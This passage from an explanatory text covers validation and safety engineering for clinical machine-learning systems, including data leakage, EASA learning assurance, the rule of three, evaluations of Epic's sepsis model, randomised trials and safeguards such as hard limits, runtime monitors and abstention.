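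Leakage means that the data contain information about the answer that the model would not have, or could not usefully have, when its prediction is needed. The obvious form is information from the future, such as a discharge diagnosis of sepsis, which doesn't exist when the alert has to fire.

An antibiotic order is harder to spot as leakage because it may already be in the record when the model calculates its score. The order predicts sepsis well because doctors prescribe antibiotics when they suspect an infection, so an alert based on it flags an infection the doctor already suspects. Like the Epic model, a model that relies on these orders can look accurate while giving staff almost no early warning.

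Deleting the antibiotic order from the inputs does not fully solve the problem, because an order for a lactate test or a blood culture also reveals what clinicians already suspect. The developers should check when and why each input enters the record. They can then remove the inputs that may reflect clinicians' suspicions, retrain the model and measure how far its performance falls.

Leakage is closely related to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on an accidental pattern. The National Academies describe a system that distinguished bears from dogs partly by the snow in the background. Engineers can look for shortcuts by changing details that should not matter, such as the background of an image or the ward number in a patient's record, and checking whether the output changes. They can also use tools that show which inputs influenced a prediction, but the National Academies call these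 tools labour-intensive and say more scalable methods are needed.

### How much data is enough?

A learning curve plots a model's performance against the amount of training data. Developers train the model on part of their data, then on more, and extend the curve to estimate how much they need. Suppose the alert's miss rate, with specificity held at 90%, follows this curve, where n is the number of sepsis cases in the training data:

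miss rate = 10% + 32% × √(500/n)

| Sepsis cases in training | Miss rate |
|---|---|
| 500 | 42% |
| 2,000 | 26% |
| 5,120 | 20% |
| 20,480 | 15% |

Meeting the 80% sensitivity requirement therefore takes about 5,100 cases, which is ten years of the hospital's records or one year from ten similar hospitals. Reducing the miss rate by another five points takes four times as many. More data of the same kind cannot bring the miss rate below 10%, because some patients with sepsis are indistinguishable from patients without it on the available measurements. To go lower, the developers would need better measurements or better labels.

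The National Academies treat the accuracy target as a trade-off among the cost of data, the errors that remain and the cost of handling those errors elsewhere in the system. An extra nursing check may cost less than finding 15,000 more cases. Learning curves are useful for this planning, but they are a poor guide to performance at a hospital whose data were not used to build them. The overall error curve can also look fine while the error for a small group is still falling steeply as data are added, so each group needs its own curve.

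### EASA's learning assurance

These practices are part of what EASA calls learning assurance. Under the definition that Bezzecchi and colleagues quote, developers must correct errors in the learning process. They must also show that the component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance, and that it generalises and withstands disturbances well enough.

The process has the shape of a W, which EASA and the company Daedalean worked out in a joint project on neural networks. It adapts the V-model by adding a second V. For the sepsis alert, the steps would be:

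1. The developers write the requirements for the model and its data.
2. They collect, label, prepare and divide the data.
3. They choose the type of model and the training method, and train it.
4. They test the trained model on the test set. This is the middle peak of the W.
5. They convert the model into software for the hospital's computers.
6. They test that software on those computers, first alone and then connected to the record system.
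7. They go back over the data and the learning process to confirm that every check took place and that the test set covered the domain.
8. They verify the model's requirements in the complete system.

In practice, developers go round parts of this loop many times. Poor results in step 4 often send them back to step 2.

Conversion is a separate stage because the model that runs in an aircraft is seldom identical to the trained one. Engineers freeze the weights, remove parts that only training needs, change the file format and may use simpler arithmetic to suit a smaller processor. EASA wants them to decide in advance how far the outputs may differ, repeat the tests with the same test set, and explain any difference in performance. They also have to assess the effect of different mathematical libraries and add realistic sensor noise to the inputs. If an optimisation changes the model's behaviour,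 the model has to go back through the learning stage.

The same precautions make sense in a hospital. Suppose the training software rescales each pulse so that a typical value becomes zero, but the hospital's software leaves out this step. With a weight of 0.4, a pulse of 90 would add 36 to the weighted sum, and almost every patient would score close to 100%, even though the trained model would have passed all its tests. A smaller discrepancy, such as one that moved a few patients from just above the alert threshold to just below it, would be harder to notice.

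Aviation's rules for learning assurance are still unfinished. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (Werner, 2026) points out that EASA sets objectives for concepts such as the operational domain, but that there are no regulatory guidelines on which tools and methods developers should use to meet them. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that comments on EASA's first proposed AI rules closed in March and that the agency had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general rules to individual parts of aviation.

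### The medical equivalents

Medicine has no single process like the W. Its closest equivalent is Good Machine Learning Practice, a set of ten principles that the International Medical Device Regulators Forum, a group of national regulators, published in January 2025. Several match the steps above. Developers should understand the intended use, keep training and test data independent, choose a suitable reference standard for the labels, and evaluate the device on data that represent the intended patients. Other principles deal with people, such as the one that developers should test how clinicians and the model perform together.

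The principles are sensible but very general. They don't specify how many patients make a data set representative, or whether independence means separate records, patients or hospitals. A developer could therefore split the data by record and still claim to follow all ten.

ISO 14971 covers risk management for all medical devices. Its steps resemble those of the functional safety assessment, and the manufacturer must also judge any risk that remains afterwards. The standard sets an order of preference for controls. If blood results arrive late, for example, the developers should first try to design a model that does not treat a missing result as normal. If that isn't enough, they could add a protective measure, such as a message that the score is incomplete. A warning in the manual comes last, because it works only if someone reads and remembers it.

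IEC 62304, the standard for the software life cycle, requires manufacturers to plan development, control versions, manage changes and resolve reported problems. It was written for conventional software, so a manufacturer can satisfy it for the code and still know too little about the training data. The Good Machine Learning Practice principles help to fill that gap.

### Knowing exactly what was built

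Suppose a nurse reports that a sepsis alert missed an obvious case. The engineers need records of which version of the model was running, which data and code produced it, what threshold the hospital had set, and which inputs the model received. Without those records, they can't reproduce the error or find out whether other hospitals are affected.

EASA therefore puts the collected data, the three data sets and the tools that transformed the data under the same version control as code. An engineer can then trace the missed patient to the requirement for that patient group, and from there to the related training cases and tests. The trace can show, for example, that the training data contained only six similar patients, but it doesn't explain why the model gave a particular score.

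Independent reviewers can catch mistakes that good record-keeping would not. The National Academies recommend that a separate team verify and validate the system using data it collects itself. They also suggest having several teams write the requirements independently, since close agreement between them suggests that the requirements are valid. This is expensive, so a small developer might settle for having one outside clinician and one outside statistician review the intended use, the labels and the data split before training begins.

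### Components from other companies

Many developers build on a model they did not train. Under EASA's paper, they should assess whether the model's original task, operational domain and performance fit the new use, whether its documentation is adequate and whether the licence allows the new use. They also need their own test data. If the supplier's documents don't show that the supplier met the relevant objectives for training, the developer has to show this another way. Developers should also switch off any functions the product doesn't need.

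EASA did not write these rules with large language models in mind, and they are hard to apply to a hospital product that summarises patients' notes using another company's model. The developer usually can't inspect the training data, so it can't rule out that they include a public test set. It also can't switch off the model's ability to give treatment advice as it could a separate module, so it can only restrict the inputs and check the outputs.

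The IEC 62304 category "software of unknown provenance" includes components whose development records are not available. The manufacturer has to state what it needs from such a component and record the exact version. For the two higher safety classes, it also has to review the supplier's published list of known faults. If a language model's owner can update it without notice, the manufacturer cannot record the exact version. The contract should therefore fix the version, require warning before it is withdrawn, and oblige the supplier to report serious problems. The developer should also keep a set of difficult clinical notes, including some with allergies buried in the text, and rerun them on any new version before the hospital uses it.

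If a supplier refuses these terms, the developer can choose another supplier or run a model with downloadable weights on its own computers. The second option lets the developer control when the model version changes, but gives it no more information about the training data.

### How often developers miss the basics

Public records of approved AI medical devices leave out a great deal about how the devices were tested. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2021) examined the FDA's public summaries for 130 AI devices approved from 2015 to 2020 and found that 93 reported no evaluation at more than one site. In *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024) examined the approval documents for 692 devices approved up to 2023. Only 3.6% of the documents gave the race or ethnicity of the people studied,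 81.6% did not give their ages, and fewer than half contained detailed performance results.

These figures are based only on public information, and a manufacturer may have tested its device at five hospitals but reported this only to the FDA. The FDA's list has also more than doubled since the later review, so current practice may be better or worse. Still, a hospital often cannot tell from the public documents whether a device suits its patients.

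*Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2023) provides more direct evidence of error in published research. Kapoor and Narayanan collected reviews that had found leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers in total. They chose fields where someone had already found the problem, so the figure does not show what share of all papers have leakage. They also re-examined research that predicted civil wars. After they corrected the errors, complex models did no better than logistic regression.

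### Is it just paperwork?

Developers often complain, sometimes rightly, that rules like these produce documents instead of safety. A team can write a 40-page data management plan after it has trained the model, and the plan will not have changed anything. The FAA has raised a more careful version of this complaint, that the draft aviation standard concentrates on process and not enough on the finished model.

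EASA's answer is proportionality, which means matching the effort to the risk and to how far people rely on the system. Its September overview gives the example of software tools used in safety work, which may not need formal approval if someone fully and independently checks their output. A hospital could apply the same principle by asking which decision each document is supposed to affect. The data requirement for the small group easily passes this test, because the developers must find more patients to meet it.

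The practices also differ in how much evidence supports them. The evidence is strongest for splitting data by patient and removing leakage, since researchers have repeatedly corrected these errors and found that apparent performance fell. Testing at other hospitals and checking results by patient group also have good support, because both regularly expose failures that don't show up in an overall figure. The case for version control and traceability is weaker but still reasonable, because nobody can investigate or undo an unrecorded change.

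The case for whole frameworks, such as the W-shaped process or the ten medical principles, rests mostly on engineering judgement. Aviation's encouraging safety record is little evidence that learning assurance works, because it comes from conventional software along with pilot training, maintenance and accident investigation. A developer with limited time should begin with the intended use, the labels and the data split, because mistakes there can invalidate every later test.

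## What testing can and cannot show

Even with sound labels and a proper data split, a test may prove less than it seems to. It may include too few cases, or cases unlike those seen on the wards, and it usually leaves out the staff who must act on the result.

### The rule of three

Suppose a hospital uses a language model to summarise patients' notes. Doctors check 300 summaries and find none that omits an allergy. The true rate of omissions could still be as high as 1%.

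If each trial has a chance p of failing, the chance that n independent trials all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which such a clean run would have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so:

p ≈ 3/n

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends this rule to surgeons who report no complications from an operation in a series of more than 30 patients.

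To show that a failure rate is below 1 in 10,000, engineers need 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of trials, so they need about 47,000 trials with no second failure. Running 30,000 trials is practical for the infusion pump, since bubble tests at one a minute would take three weeks. Comparing 30,000 summaries with the original notes would take doctors 5,000 hours at ten minutes each.

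The rule also assumes that the trials resemble real use and that someone recognises every failure. If the doctors miss half of the omitted allergies, the upper bound after 300 summaries with no detected omissions is 2%. Testing 300 summaries of notes written by the same five doctors also provides less evidence than testing 300 from across the hospital.

### One failure in a billion hours

The most critical aircraft functions must not fail catastrophically more than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take three billion hours without a failure. Running day and night, one copy of the system would need about 340,000 years to reach that total, and 10,000 copies would need about 34 years.

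In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli made a similar calculation at NASA for an even stricter target, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure during a ten-hour flight. Engineers testing one copy of the system would expect to wait 1.1 million years for a failure, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once. They can rarely afford to test more than ten.

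Running tests faster than real time helps only when a system receives inputs infrequently. Butler and Finelli calculate that if software receives one input a month in use, and each test takes a tenth of a second, engineers could reach the same target in 16 days. Flight-control software receives ten or more inputs a second, so engineers can't speed up its tests this way. The sepsis alert receives inputs slowly enough that a computer could score years of past admissions in minutes, but someone still has to find enough patients with sepsis and confirm the diagnosis.

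*Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) reaches the same conclusion using Bayesian statistics, which combine earlier beliefs with new evidence. If an observer starts with no opinion about the software and it then runs for t hours without a failure, the chance that it will run for another s hours without one is t/(t + s). After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is one in two, and the chance of another billion is about one in a million.

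Evidence from a company's past projects can fill only part of the gap. Suppose its development method has produced sufficiently reliable software in all ten previous projects. If nothing else is known about the method, Littlewood and Strigini would put the chance that the eleventh succeeds at 11/12, or about 92%. That is useful, but far short of the confidence that the target calls for.

Finding and fixing faults brings diminishing returns because the most frequent faults tend to appear first. In one system, total testing time grew nearly twelvefold while the average time to the next failure grew less than fourfold. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so engineers can't simply assume the system is as reliable as it was before. The same applies to retraining a sepsis model, which may change all of its weights.

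According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the general safety standard, IEC 61508, highly recommends statistical testing for software at SIL 4 but recognises that such tests can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Even so, Littlewood and Strigini note that a target of one failure in a billion hours means roughly a 10% chance of at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years, which seems reasonable to ask of one system among many.

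Testing is much more useful for modest targets. Showing that a system meets the most lenient requirement at SIL 1, one dangerous failure in 100,000 hours, takes 300,000 hours of testing without a dangerous failure. Running continuously, 35 copies could complete this in a year.

### What fifty patients can show

The sepsis alert's problem is different, because it fails often and the developers want to know how often. The approximate 95% margin of error for a sensitivity s measured on n patients is:

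margin = 1.96 × √(s × (1 − s)/n)

The sensitivity of 40% measured on the small group of 50 patients has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points either way. A slightly more accurate formula gives the interval of 28% to 54% quoted earlier. Halving the margin would take 200 patients. The sensitivity of 80% measured on all 500 sepsis patients has a margin of 3.5 points.

Fifty patients are therefore enough to show that the alert fails the small group, since even 54% is far below the required 80%. But they are too few to show that it works, because if it had detected 40 of the 50, the measured sensitivity would be 80% while the true figure could easily be 70%.

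Checking many groups also makes a misleading result more likely. If the developers calculate 95% intervals for 20 groups, on average one interval will miss the true value by chance. They should decide beforehand which groups matter most, and collect new data on any group with poor results before concluding that the alert works poorly for that group.

### What replaces code coverage

Bezzecchi and colleagues point out that code coverage reveals little about a neural network, because a single test can reach 100%. Developers therefore have to measure how the model behaves on different kinds of input.

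**Results by scenario and subgroup.** The National Academies want error rates for each scenario in the catalogue, such as patients with sepsis but no fever. The choice of measure matters as much as the choice of groups. Researchers often report discrimination, which is how well a model ranks patients. They usually measure it with the AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

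A good AUROC can hide a bad alert. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version of Epic's sepsis model at three hospitals near Boston:

| | Youngest patients (under 34) | Oldest patients (over 69) |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Sensitivity | 35% | 67% |
| Specificity | 99% | 68% |

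The model ranks young patients by sepsis risk more accurately than older ones, but at the threshold the researchers used, it misses almost two-thirds of sepsis cases among the young. A developer who compared only AUROCs would conclude that the model served older patients worse. A lower threshold for young patients might find more cases without adding many false alerts, since so few young patients get them now.

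A model is well calibrated if its probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. If it gives 200 patients a sepsis risk of about 30%, about 60 of them should have sepsis. If only 24 do, the model overestimates the risk. A well-calibrated model can still be useless for deciding whom to examine. In a hospital where 5% of patients have sepsis, a model that gave every patient a 5% risk would be perfectly calibrated, but it would not distinguish the patients who have sepsis from those who don't.

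In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) measured an average gap of about five percentage points between the Epic model's scores and the observed risk. That gap is large relative to the 2.9% of patients who had sepsis. They also warn that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, though a doctor could easily assume it does.

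Engineers test **robustness** by changing the inputs in realistic ways and measuring how much the outputs change. For the alert, they could add two beats per minute to every pulse reading or delay every lactate result by an hour, then count how many patients cross the threshold. They can also search for changes designed to make the model give wrong outputs. The National Academies report that researchers have not raised accuracy much above 70% on one public benchmark of images altered this way.

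Developers can test a sepsis alert for spurious cues by changing the recorded times of blood tests. Doctors rarely order one at 3 a.m. unless they are worried, so a model could learn to treat the hour as a sign of their worry. If shifting all the timestamps changes the scores, the developers should investigate.

To test whether software flags unfamiliar cases, developers can leave a known condition out of the training data and then try the software on patients who have that condition. The result indicates how the software will handle unforeseen cases only if those cases resemble the condition the developers left out. The National Academies point out that nobody can check this assumption before release.

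All these tests examine the model more than the hospital using it. According to the National Academies, methods for evaluating complete systems in use are much less developed than those for evaluating models.

### The ladder of clinical evidence

Medical researchers study the complete system in stages. Each stage costs more than the last but lets them answer questions they could not answer earlier.

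| Stage | What happens to the sepsis alert | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | Developers run it on past patients whom they kept out of training | Whether it works at other hospitals |
| External validation | Researchers test it on patients at hospitals that played no part in its development | Whether live data arrive complete and on time, if the test uses old records |
| Silent running | It scores current patients, but staff don't see the alerts | How staff respond and whether patients benefit |
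| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or wards have the alert | Whether the benefit holds elsewhere or after an update |

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Hundreds of American hospitals were using the first version of Epic's sepsis prediction model before independent researchers published a large test of it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 7% of the stays.

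Epic's sepsis model had an AUROC of 0.63, although Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. It missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%, while producing alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Staff would have had to examine about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. The model identified only 183 cases that doctors had not treated promptly, or 7% of all sepsis cases.

Much of the difference between the Michigan team's results and Epic's came from how each defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and excluded scores produced after clinicians had acted. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but its definition of sepsis was not the one that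 matters to patients.

Epic released a second version in 2022, which uses a large set of decision trees and which hospitals can retrain on their own data. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, studied it in 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. They compared both versions on the same patients:

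| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC across the four systems | 0.65–0.84 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of alerts that were correct, at 60% sensitivity | 7–14% | 13–26% |

The new version was better at every site. The researchers also ran the test that had exposed the first version's weakness, counting only scores from before clinicians had ordered antibiotics, lactate tests or cultures. The new version kept most of its accuracy, with an AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90.

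Health systems still needed very different alert thresholds to reach 60% sensitivity, such as 14 at one and 37 at another. A hospital that copied another's threshold could therefore miss many cases or give its nurses too many alerts.

The 60% sensitivity figure also leaves out some patients. The model is unreliable in the first hour if there is no blood count, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan. If none of them got a useful alert, the model's sensitivity for all sepsis patients there was about 42%.

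### Silent running

The four health systems were already using the new version, and its alerts may have influenced which patients doctors tested and treated. Those decisions help determine who counts as having sepsis. Running the model silently, with its alerts hidden from doctors, avoids this problem.

Dutta and colleagues silently ran a locally trained copy during 198,494 visits and stays at the nine hospitals of the Mass General Brigham health system. They judged the same scores against three accepted definitions of sepsis. Depending on the definition, the AUROC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94 and the number of patients with sepsis from 2,366 to 5,832. A vendor can therefore improve its figures by choosing a favourable definition, and published results are hard to compare unless they use the same one.

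The AUROC also depends on the mix of patients. About two-thirds of the visits ended with the patient going home from the emergency department, and giving most of those patients a low score is fairly easy. Under the definition the model was trained to predict, the AUROC was 0.89 for everyone but only 0.75 for patients admitted through the emergency department. The lower figure is more relevant to a hospital that wants an alert for its wards.

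Tuttle and colleagues, who also ran the model silently, found that its measured accuracy depends on which scores researchers count. The model produces a new score every 15 minutes. The usual method uses each patient's highest score, taken from the eight hours before onset for patients with sepsis, and gave an AUROC of 0.86. When they instead checked throughout the stay whether a high score was followed by sepsis within eight hours, the AUROC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every correct one. Silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one reduced the AUROC to 0.53, little better than guessing, perhaps because early false alerts suppressed later correct ones.

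Their hospitals used Epic's general version without local training, which may explain part of the fall. Dutta and colleagues also assessed individual scores over eight hours and obtained 0.84, though with a different method. Still, nurses respond to individual alerts, so a hospital should ask for both kinds of result.

### Randomised trials

None of these studies measured whether the alert helped patients, and accuracy is an imperfect guide to that. Tarabichi, Cheng and colleagues (2022) randomised about 600 emergency patients whom the first version of Epic's model had flagged. Patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours when doctors and pharmacists saw the alert, and 3.0 hours when they did not. Even a weak model can help if its alerts reach people who can act quickly. The benefit might not carry over to a ward with no pharmacist watching for alerts.

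Effects on deaths are much harder to measure. Suppose 20% of sepsis patients die and an alert would reduce this to 18%. A trial would need about 12,000 sepsis patients for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The invented hospital would take 24 years to treat that many. Researchers therefore often measure something that changes sooner, such as the time to antibiotics.

The MASAI trial of breast screening in Sweden shows what a large trial can achieve. It randomly assigned about 106,000 women to standard screening, in which two radiologists read each mammogram, or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software rated each mammogram for cancer risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist read most of these mammograms, and two read those with the highest risk.

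| | AI-supported screening | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| Cancers diagnosed between screenings | 82 (1.55 per 1,000) | 93 (1.76 per 1,000) |

Radiologists in the AI group also did 44% fewer readings. Finding more cancers is not necessarily a benefit, because some cancers would never have caused harm. The trial's main measure was therefore the number of cancers diagnosed between screenings, which Gommers and colleagues (2026) reported in *The Lancet*. The rate was 12% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. The trial is good evidence that AI support was not much worse than two readers on this measure, but it doesn't establish that AI support was better.

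MASAI tested one AI product with experienced radiologists in one part of Sweden, and did not measure deaths. It still provides much stronger evidence than a retrospective test could, because it measured the combined performance of radiologists and software.

### Recalls and missing validation

Few AI devices have evidence of this quality, and the lack of it may contribute to recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices* (2025) examined 950 devices that the FDA had authorised. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, and about 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. Recalls were concentrated among devices with no reported clinical validation.

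The link between missing validation and recalls does not prove that validation would have prevented them. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but had more than 90% of the recalls, so the type of company may explain part of the pattern. A recall can be a minor software correction, and a company that watches its products closely may find more to correct. But many of the recalls involved wrong measurements or diagnoses, which clinical testing could plausibly have caught.

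### Benchmarks for medical language models

Developers usually test medical language models on benchmarks. Early benchmarks used multiple-choice questions from medical exams, which measure whether a model can pick the right answer when the question already contains the relevant facts. OpenAI's *HealthBench* (2025) is more realistic, with 5,000 health conversations and grading criteria written by 262 doctors, such as whether a reply recommends emergency care when it should. Another language model grades the replies.

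Benchmarks make it easy to compare models, but the National Academies distinguish them from safety metrics, which measure outcomes that matter in operation. An average score can also hide a few dangerous replies. Even if a model answered all 5,000 conversations without a dangerous error, its true rate of such errors could be as high as six in 10,000 conversations by the rule of three, or 600 a month for a service that handles a million health conversations in that time. The FDA's proposed competency assessment would therefore add clinical confirmation after benchmarking.

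Test results can change greatly when real users are involved. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain written medical scenarios and asked them what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three language models, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home.

The models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases when given the full scenarios directly. People using the same models named one in less than 35% of cases, no better than the control group. Users often left out important details, and the models sometimes mixed good suggestions with bad ones. Tests with simulated patients did not predict these failures.

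The three models are now well behind the best, and newer ones may ask better questions. The participants were also acting out scenarios, so they may have described symptoms less fully than real patients would. Even so, benchmark scores can't replace testing with users, because these models scored high and the people using them still didn't benefit.

Results can be better when the users are clinicians. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) studied 39,849 patient visits at 15 clinics in Nairobi, where a language model reviewed clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the visits found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. The study found no clear difference between the two groups in how many patients later said they felt better. OpenAI,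 which made the underlying model, helped run the study. The clinics had coached their staff to use the tool, so a clinic that only installed it might see less improvement.

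## Safeguards around the model: limits, fallbacks and human checks

The sepsis alert misses one case in five, and no realistic amount of testing could show that a learned model never fails. Engineers therefore design the rest of the system so that a wrong output does as little damage as possible.

### The order of safeguards

Some safeguards work only if a person or a machine does the right thing at the moment of danger. Engineers prefer the ones that depend on this least. For example, suppose a learned model controls insulin pumps on a ward for patients with diabetes. Too much insulin can lower a patient's blood sugar so far that it kills them. (The pump and its numbers are invented.)

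| Safeguard, strongest first | For the insulin pump | What can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the hazard | The cartridge holds too little insulin for a fatal overdose | A nurse fits a new cartridge too soon |
| Limit what the output can do | The pump refuses any rate above a fixed maximum | A rate below the maximum is still too high for this patient |
| Detect errors and fall back | A separate program spots a suspicious rate and switches to a simpler controller | The program cannot recognise this kind of error |
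| Warn people | An alarm calls a nurse | The nurse is busy, or has learned to ignore the alarm |

Varshney and Alemzadeh illustrate the top row with an airship. Leaving out hydrogen removes the fire hazard, whereas equipment that stops hydrogen from igniting has to work every time. For machine learning, they suggest using models that people can interpret and leaving out inputs that do not cause the outcome. A doctor who read the sepsis model's weights might notice that the score rises with the ward number, and the developers could then delete that input. Varshney and Alemzadeh accept that these restrictions may lower measured accuracy. The restrictions also remove only some hazards, since a model with sensible inputs still misses some patients with sepsis.

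### Hard limits

A hard limit is a rule in ordinary software that blocks any model output beyond a set bound. Suppose an insulin pump allows at most 0.1 units per kilogram of body weight an hour, or 7 units an hour for a 70 kg patient. If the model outputs 70 units, the rule blocks the dose. Programmers can test this rule thoroughly because it only compares two numbers, and they don't need to know why the model went wrong.

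The limit makes the worst errors less harmful, but a dose within it can still be wrong. A patient who has not eaten may need 1 unit an hour, and 7 could be dangerous. Engineers can also limit the total dose over several hours and how quickly the rate may rise. But stricter limits block correct doses for the few patients who need unusually large ones. Many hospital pumps therefore have soft limits as well, which a nurse can override after a warning. A soft limit works as a warning, so it belongs in the bottom row of the table.

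A limit can also fail when it uses the same wrong input as the model. If a nurse enters a 70 kg patient's weight in pounds, the system records it as 154 kg and the maximum rises to 15.4 units an hour. The model uses the same weight, so it may recommend about twice the right dose, and the limit will allow it.

A hospital can more easily limit what an assistant built on a language model does than what it says. The hospital could let the assistant order from a list of only 20 drugs, and have the ordering software reject any drug on the patient's allergy list. This allergy check works no matter how persuasive the assistant's reasoning is, provided someone has recorded the allergy.

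### Monitors, backups and safe states

A runtime monitor is a separate component that watches a model in operation and triggers a safe response when something looks wrong. It can check whether the inputs are complete, the output is plausible and the patient is responding as expected.

The safe response is often to switch to a simple backup that engineers have thoroughly verified. An insulin pump, for example, could switch to a fixed rate that a doctor has set for each patient. The fixed rate would control blood sugar less well than the model usually does, but engineers can predict how it will behave.

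The monitor has to switch to the backup while the backup can still prevent harm. Suppose insulin already in the body can lower a patient's blood sugar by another 3 millimoles per litre after the pump stops, and levels below 4 are dangerous. The monitor would have to switch at 7, because switching at 4 would be too late. But 7 is an ordinary reading for many of these patients, so the monitor would keep interrupting a model that was working well. Engineers could make the monitor account for how fast the level is falling and how much insulin the patient has recently had. Each refinement makes the monitor more useful but harder to verify.

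A safe state is a condition in which a system can remain without causing harm, at least until someone repairs it. For a train, this usually means stopping. An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a stopped car can still cause harm. In San Francisco, for example, stationary robotaxis have got in firefighters' way.

Hospitals often cannot rely on stopping a machine as a safe fallback, because the patient's illness continues. People with diabetes who make almost no insulin can become dangerously ill within hours without a supply. A patient who cannot breathe unaided can die within minutes if a ventilator stops. The safe response can also differ between patients, since an insulin pump should stop for someone whose blood sugar is falling fast but continue for someone whose level is high.

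Switching off the sepsis alert is especially misleading, because a nurse cannot tell whether a silent alert is broken or has found no sign of sepsis. Its safe state has to include a clear message that the alert is not working and another way to find patients with sepsis. Nurses could calculate NEWS2, a score based on vital signs. If the sensitivity of 73% and specificity of 82% from the ambulance study held on the wards, NEWS2 would find 365 of a year's 500 sepsis cases and raise 1,710 false alarms, compared with 400 cases and 950 false alarms for the alert. That is good enough for an outage lasting an afternoon, if the ward has enough nurses to do it.

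### Shared blind spots

Redundancy means having several channels do the same job. If three sensors each give one wrong reading in 1,000, and their errors are independent, at least two will be wrong at once only about three times in a million. Three copies of the sepsis model would not provide this benefit, because they would all miss the same patients.

Monitors have the same weakness in a milder form. Suppose a model makes 10 errors in 1,000 cases. An independent monitor that catches 90% of errors leaves 1 undetected. Now suppose the monitor cannot detect half of the errors, perhaps because it relies on the same faulty input as the model. It misses those 5 and catches 90% of the other 5, which leaves 5.5 undetected errors in 1,000 cases.

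If e is the model's error rate, b the share of errors to which the monitor is blind, and c the share of the remaining errors that it catches, then:

undetected error rate = e × [b + (1 − b) × (1 − c)]

Raising c from 90% to 99% would reduce undetected errors only from 5.5 to about 5.1 in 1,000. Halving the blind spot, b, to 25% would reduce them to about 3.3. Giving the monitor different information is therefore usually better than refining how it uses the same information. NEWS2 is a poor monitor of the sepsis model for patients whose heart medicine slows their pulse, because both use the pulse. A nurse who notices that such a patient has become confused may catch the error.

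Developers who test a monitor on errors they invented can easily overlook its blind spots, because they tend to invent errors they expect it to catch. A better test is to collect the model's real errors, such as the 100 sepsis cases the alert missed last year, and count how many the monitor would have flagged.

If the independent monitor also flags 5% of the model's 990 correct outputs, it raises about 50 false alarms for every 9 errors it catches. This may be acceptable if each alarm triggers a harmless automatic check, but probably not if each one calls a nurse.

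### Abstention

A model can also abstain, giving no prediction and passing the case to a person. Suppose the sepsis alert gives no score for 500 admissions a year because blood results are missing. Sixty of these patients have sepsis, and the model would have detected 30 of them. If nurses examine all 500 and recognise 48 of the 60, the hospital finds 18 more cases than the model would have.

Abstention also makes the model's own figures look better. The alert now detects 370 of the 440 sepsis cases it scores, so its sensitivity rises from 80% to 84% even though the model is unchanged. Hospitals should therefore ask vendors how often a model abstains and what happens to those patients.

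Developers usually make a model abstain when its score is close to the decision threshold. Varshney and Alemzadeh explain that this can fail for patients unlike anyone in the training data. When a sepsis model has plenty of similar training cases, a score near the threshold means that patients with and without sepsis look alike. But for a rare combination of measurements, the score depends mainly on the model's built-in assumptions, so it can be far from the threshold and the model won't abstain. They recommend always sending such rare cases to a person. Human review takes time, so a system that must respond within milliseconds can only stop or switch to a backup.

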